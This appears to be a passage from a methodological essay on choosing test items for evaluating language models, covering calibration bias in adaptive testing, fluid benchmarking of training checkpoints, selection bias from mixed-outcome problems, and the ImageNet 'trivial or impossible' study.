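Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the bias in simulations, where they knew the true parameters. They used a bank of 788 items calibrated on 500 simulated people. For test-takers at some middling ability levels, over 90% of the items in a 20-item adaptive test had overestimated discrimination, compared with about half in a test of randomly chosen items.

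As a result, the tests appeared more precise than they were. Their reported information was roughly 12% to 24% too high over a wide range of abilities when the calibration sample was 1,000 people. With 500 people, it was about 30% too high, and close to 40% in the worst case. If reported information is 40% too high, a reported standard error of 0.30 should be about 0.35, and a rule that stops the test at 0.30 will stop it too early. The ability estimates remained nearly unbiased.

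Calibrating on more people reduces the errors that cause the problem. Another remedy is to choose the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate and ignore discrimination. Olea and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the overstatement but made the ability estimates noticeably less accurate. A compromise is to choose items almost at random at first and give information more weight as the test goes on. At most ability levels, this lowered the share of overestimated items by only 5% to 10%, but it did not make the ability estimates less accurate.

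Researchers can also calibrate the bank twice on separate samples, using one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score the answers, just as they can select problems with half of the attempts and measure them with the other half. The drawback is similar, since splitting a fixed calibration sample makes both sets of estimates noisier.

For language models, calibrations can also go out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated school science questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At their strictest stopping rule, the average error in the ability estimates was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by release date.

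### Following a model through training

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They calibrated six benchmarks on the results of 102 language models, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. The tests gave early checkpoints mostly easy items and later ones harder items.

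They compared this with two simpler methods. The table shows the results with 50 items per benchmark, and lower is better on both measures. Rank error measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Variation measures how much scores jumped between successive checkpoints, relative to the overall change during training.

| Items | Score | Rank error | Variation |
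|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random | Estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive | Estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement in rank error came from replacing the percentage with an ability estimate, while most of the reduction in variation came from choosing items adaptively. Percentage correct on adaptive items would track training badly, because the items get harder as the model improves. A mixed-outcome filter resembles scoring adaptive items this way, since it matches problems to the model without putting the results on a common scale.

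Choosing items for high discrimination also avoided many faulty ones. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive selection of the same size.

A calibration sample of 102 is small by the standards of Olea and colleagues' simulations, so the standard errors in this study may be too low. That matters for one of the study's experiments, in which the test stopped when it reached a target standard error, after 20 to more than 80 items. It doesn't affect the table, which compares the methods' actual results.

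Hofmann and colleagues also point out that items none of the 102 models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't rank them by difficulty. If a new model solved some of them, the scale would need recalibrating.

### Choosing problems by one model's results

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training changes how a model reasons, and tests two checkpoints, with abilities of 0 and 2, each on problems it solves 25–75% of the time. In the one-parameter model, those problems have difficulties from −1.1 to 1.1 for the earlier checkpoint and from 0.9 to 3.1 for the later one, so almost no problem is in both sets. If models express more doubt on harder problems, the later checkpoint will express more doubt on its set, even if training hasn't changed how much doubt it expresses on any given problem.

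Using one model's mixed-outcome problems for both models creates a different bias. Suppose models A and B each always solve 70% of a benchmark, solve 20% of it half the time, and never solve the other 10%, so both have an average success rate of 80%. Suppose also that A's success rate on a problem is independent of B's. On A's mixed-outcome problems, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 80%, so A looks much worse.

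On a hard benchmark, the same rule makes A look better than B. Suppose each model always solves 10% of the problems, never solves 70%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. Both average 20% overall, but if their results are unrelated, A succeeds on 50% of attempts at its own mixed-outcome problems and B on only 20%. In practice, the same problems tend to be hard for different models, so the differences would be smaller.

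The rule also exaggerates how much A's reasoning steps matter. On the selected problems, the expected sum of squared step effects is 0.25 for A. Only a fifth of these problems are mixed-outcome for B, so B's average is 0.05. A's steps would seem five times as influential by this measure, although the two models are alike. Bogdan and colleagues tested their second model on questions chosen for the first, so it was in the same position as B.

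### Trivial and impossible images

Researchers comparing image classifiers met a related problem before reasoning models existed. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022) studied the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, then a standard test of image recognition. They called an image trivial if all the networks classified it correctly and impossible if all of them got it wrong, allowing one exception for the set of 11 varied networks.

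| Networks compared | Trivial | Impossible | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 variants of one network, ResNet-18 | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 11 networks of very different designs | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |

Each network answered once per image, so an image of intermediate difficulty is one on which the networks disagreed, not one that any single network sometimes got right.

Meding and colleagues measured how often two networks were right or wrong on the same images, using a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The ResNet-18 variants scored around 0.7. Two networks that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of images by chance, and a score of 0.7 means they agree on about 87%. When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images, the scores fell sharply, and many pairs of very different networks scored close to zero.

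They concluded that the easy and impossible images had hidden real differences between networks. This is a good reason to look at the images in between, but the low agreement scores describe only about 40% of the dataset. Reporting only those scores could give the impression that the networks make nearly independent decisions, when they agree on most images.

The selection itself also lowers the scores. With only two networks, removing the images that both got right or both got wrong would leave only those on which they disagreed, whatever the networks were like. Meding and colleagues reply that two networks can still agree on the images that remain. That is true with 11 or 13 networks, and the effect is much weaker then. They could have avoided this effect by choosing the images with one group of networks and comparing another.

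### Three ways to choose problems for several models

The simplest way to compare models is to give them all the same problems. To shrink a benchmark, *MINCE* (2026) uses the results of seven models to choose one subset, then gives that subset to every model. Differences between models therefore can't come from differences between problems. But a fixed set may be too easy for some models and too hard for others, and if the researchers chose it by success rate, it matters whose success rate they used.

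Overlapping sets give every model some shared items and some of its own. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses shared items to put models on one scale. Nine reference models attempt each candidate item 40 times, and the researchers keep the item if at least one model succeeds 20% to 80% of the time. This rule doesn't favour any one reference model, but it still discards items that are very easy or very hard for all nine.

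A new model first attempts these shared items. If they are too easy or too hard for it, a search procedure creates new items that it passes about half the time, and the reference models attempt those too, so that the new items can be placed on the same difficulty scale. This works poorly if the new model is far stronger than all nine reference models. If a reference model fails an item in all forty attempts, its success rate is probably below about 7%, but that is not enough to determine how hard the item is.

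Interpretability researchers can also measure step importance on the shared problems for every model. If a difference between models appears on each model's own problems but not on the shared ones, the choice of problems is a likely explanation.

The third option is to sample problems from every success-rate band and weight each band by its share of the benchmark. Even if researchers do this separately for each model and select different problems, each weighted average describes the same benchmark.

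| Choice of problems | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common set | The models face identical problems | The set may suit some models better than others |
| Overlapping sets | Each model gets informative problems, and the shared ones allow a check | The comparison depends on a few shared problems or on a model that links the sets |
| Full-range sample | The averages describe the whole benchmark | Many rollouts go to problems where steps have little effect |

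Even testing on the same problems doesn't show what has changed when a model improves. If an early checkpoint solves a problem 50% of the time and a later one solves it 95% of the time, the later one's steps will have smaller effects whether or not it reasons differently. Comparing the checkpoints at equal success rates avoids this but requires different problems. Since researchers can't hold both the problem and the success rate constant, it would be best to report both comparisons. A change in the relative importance of plans and calculations would be more convincing if it appeared in both.
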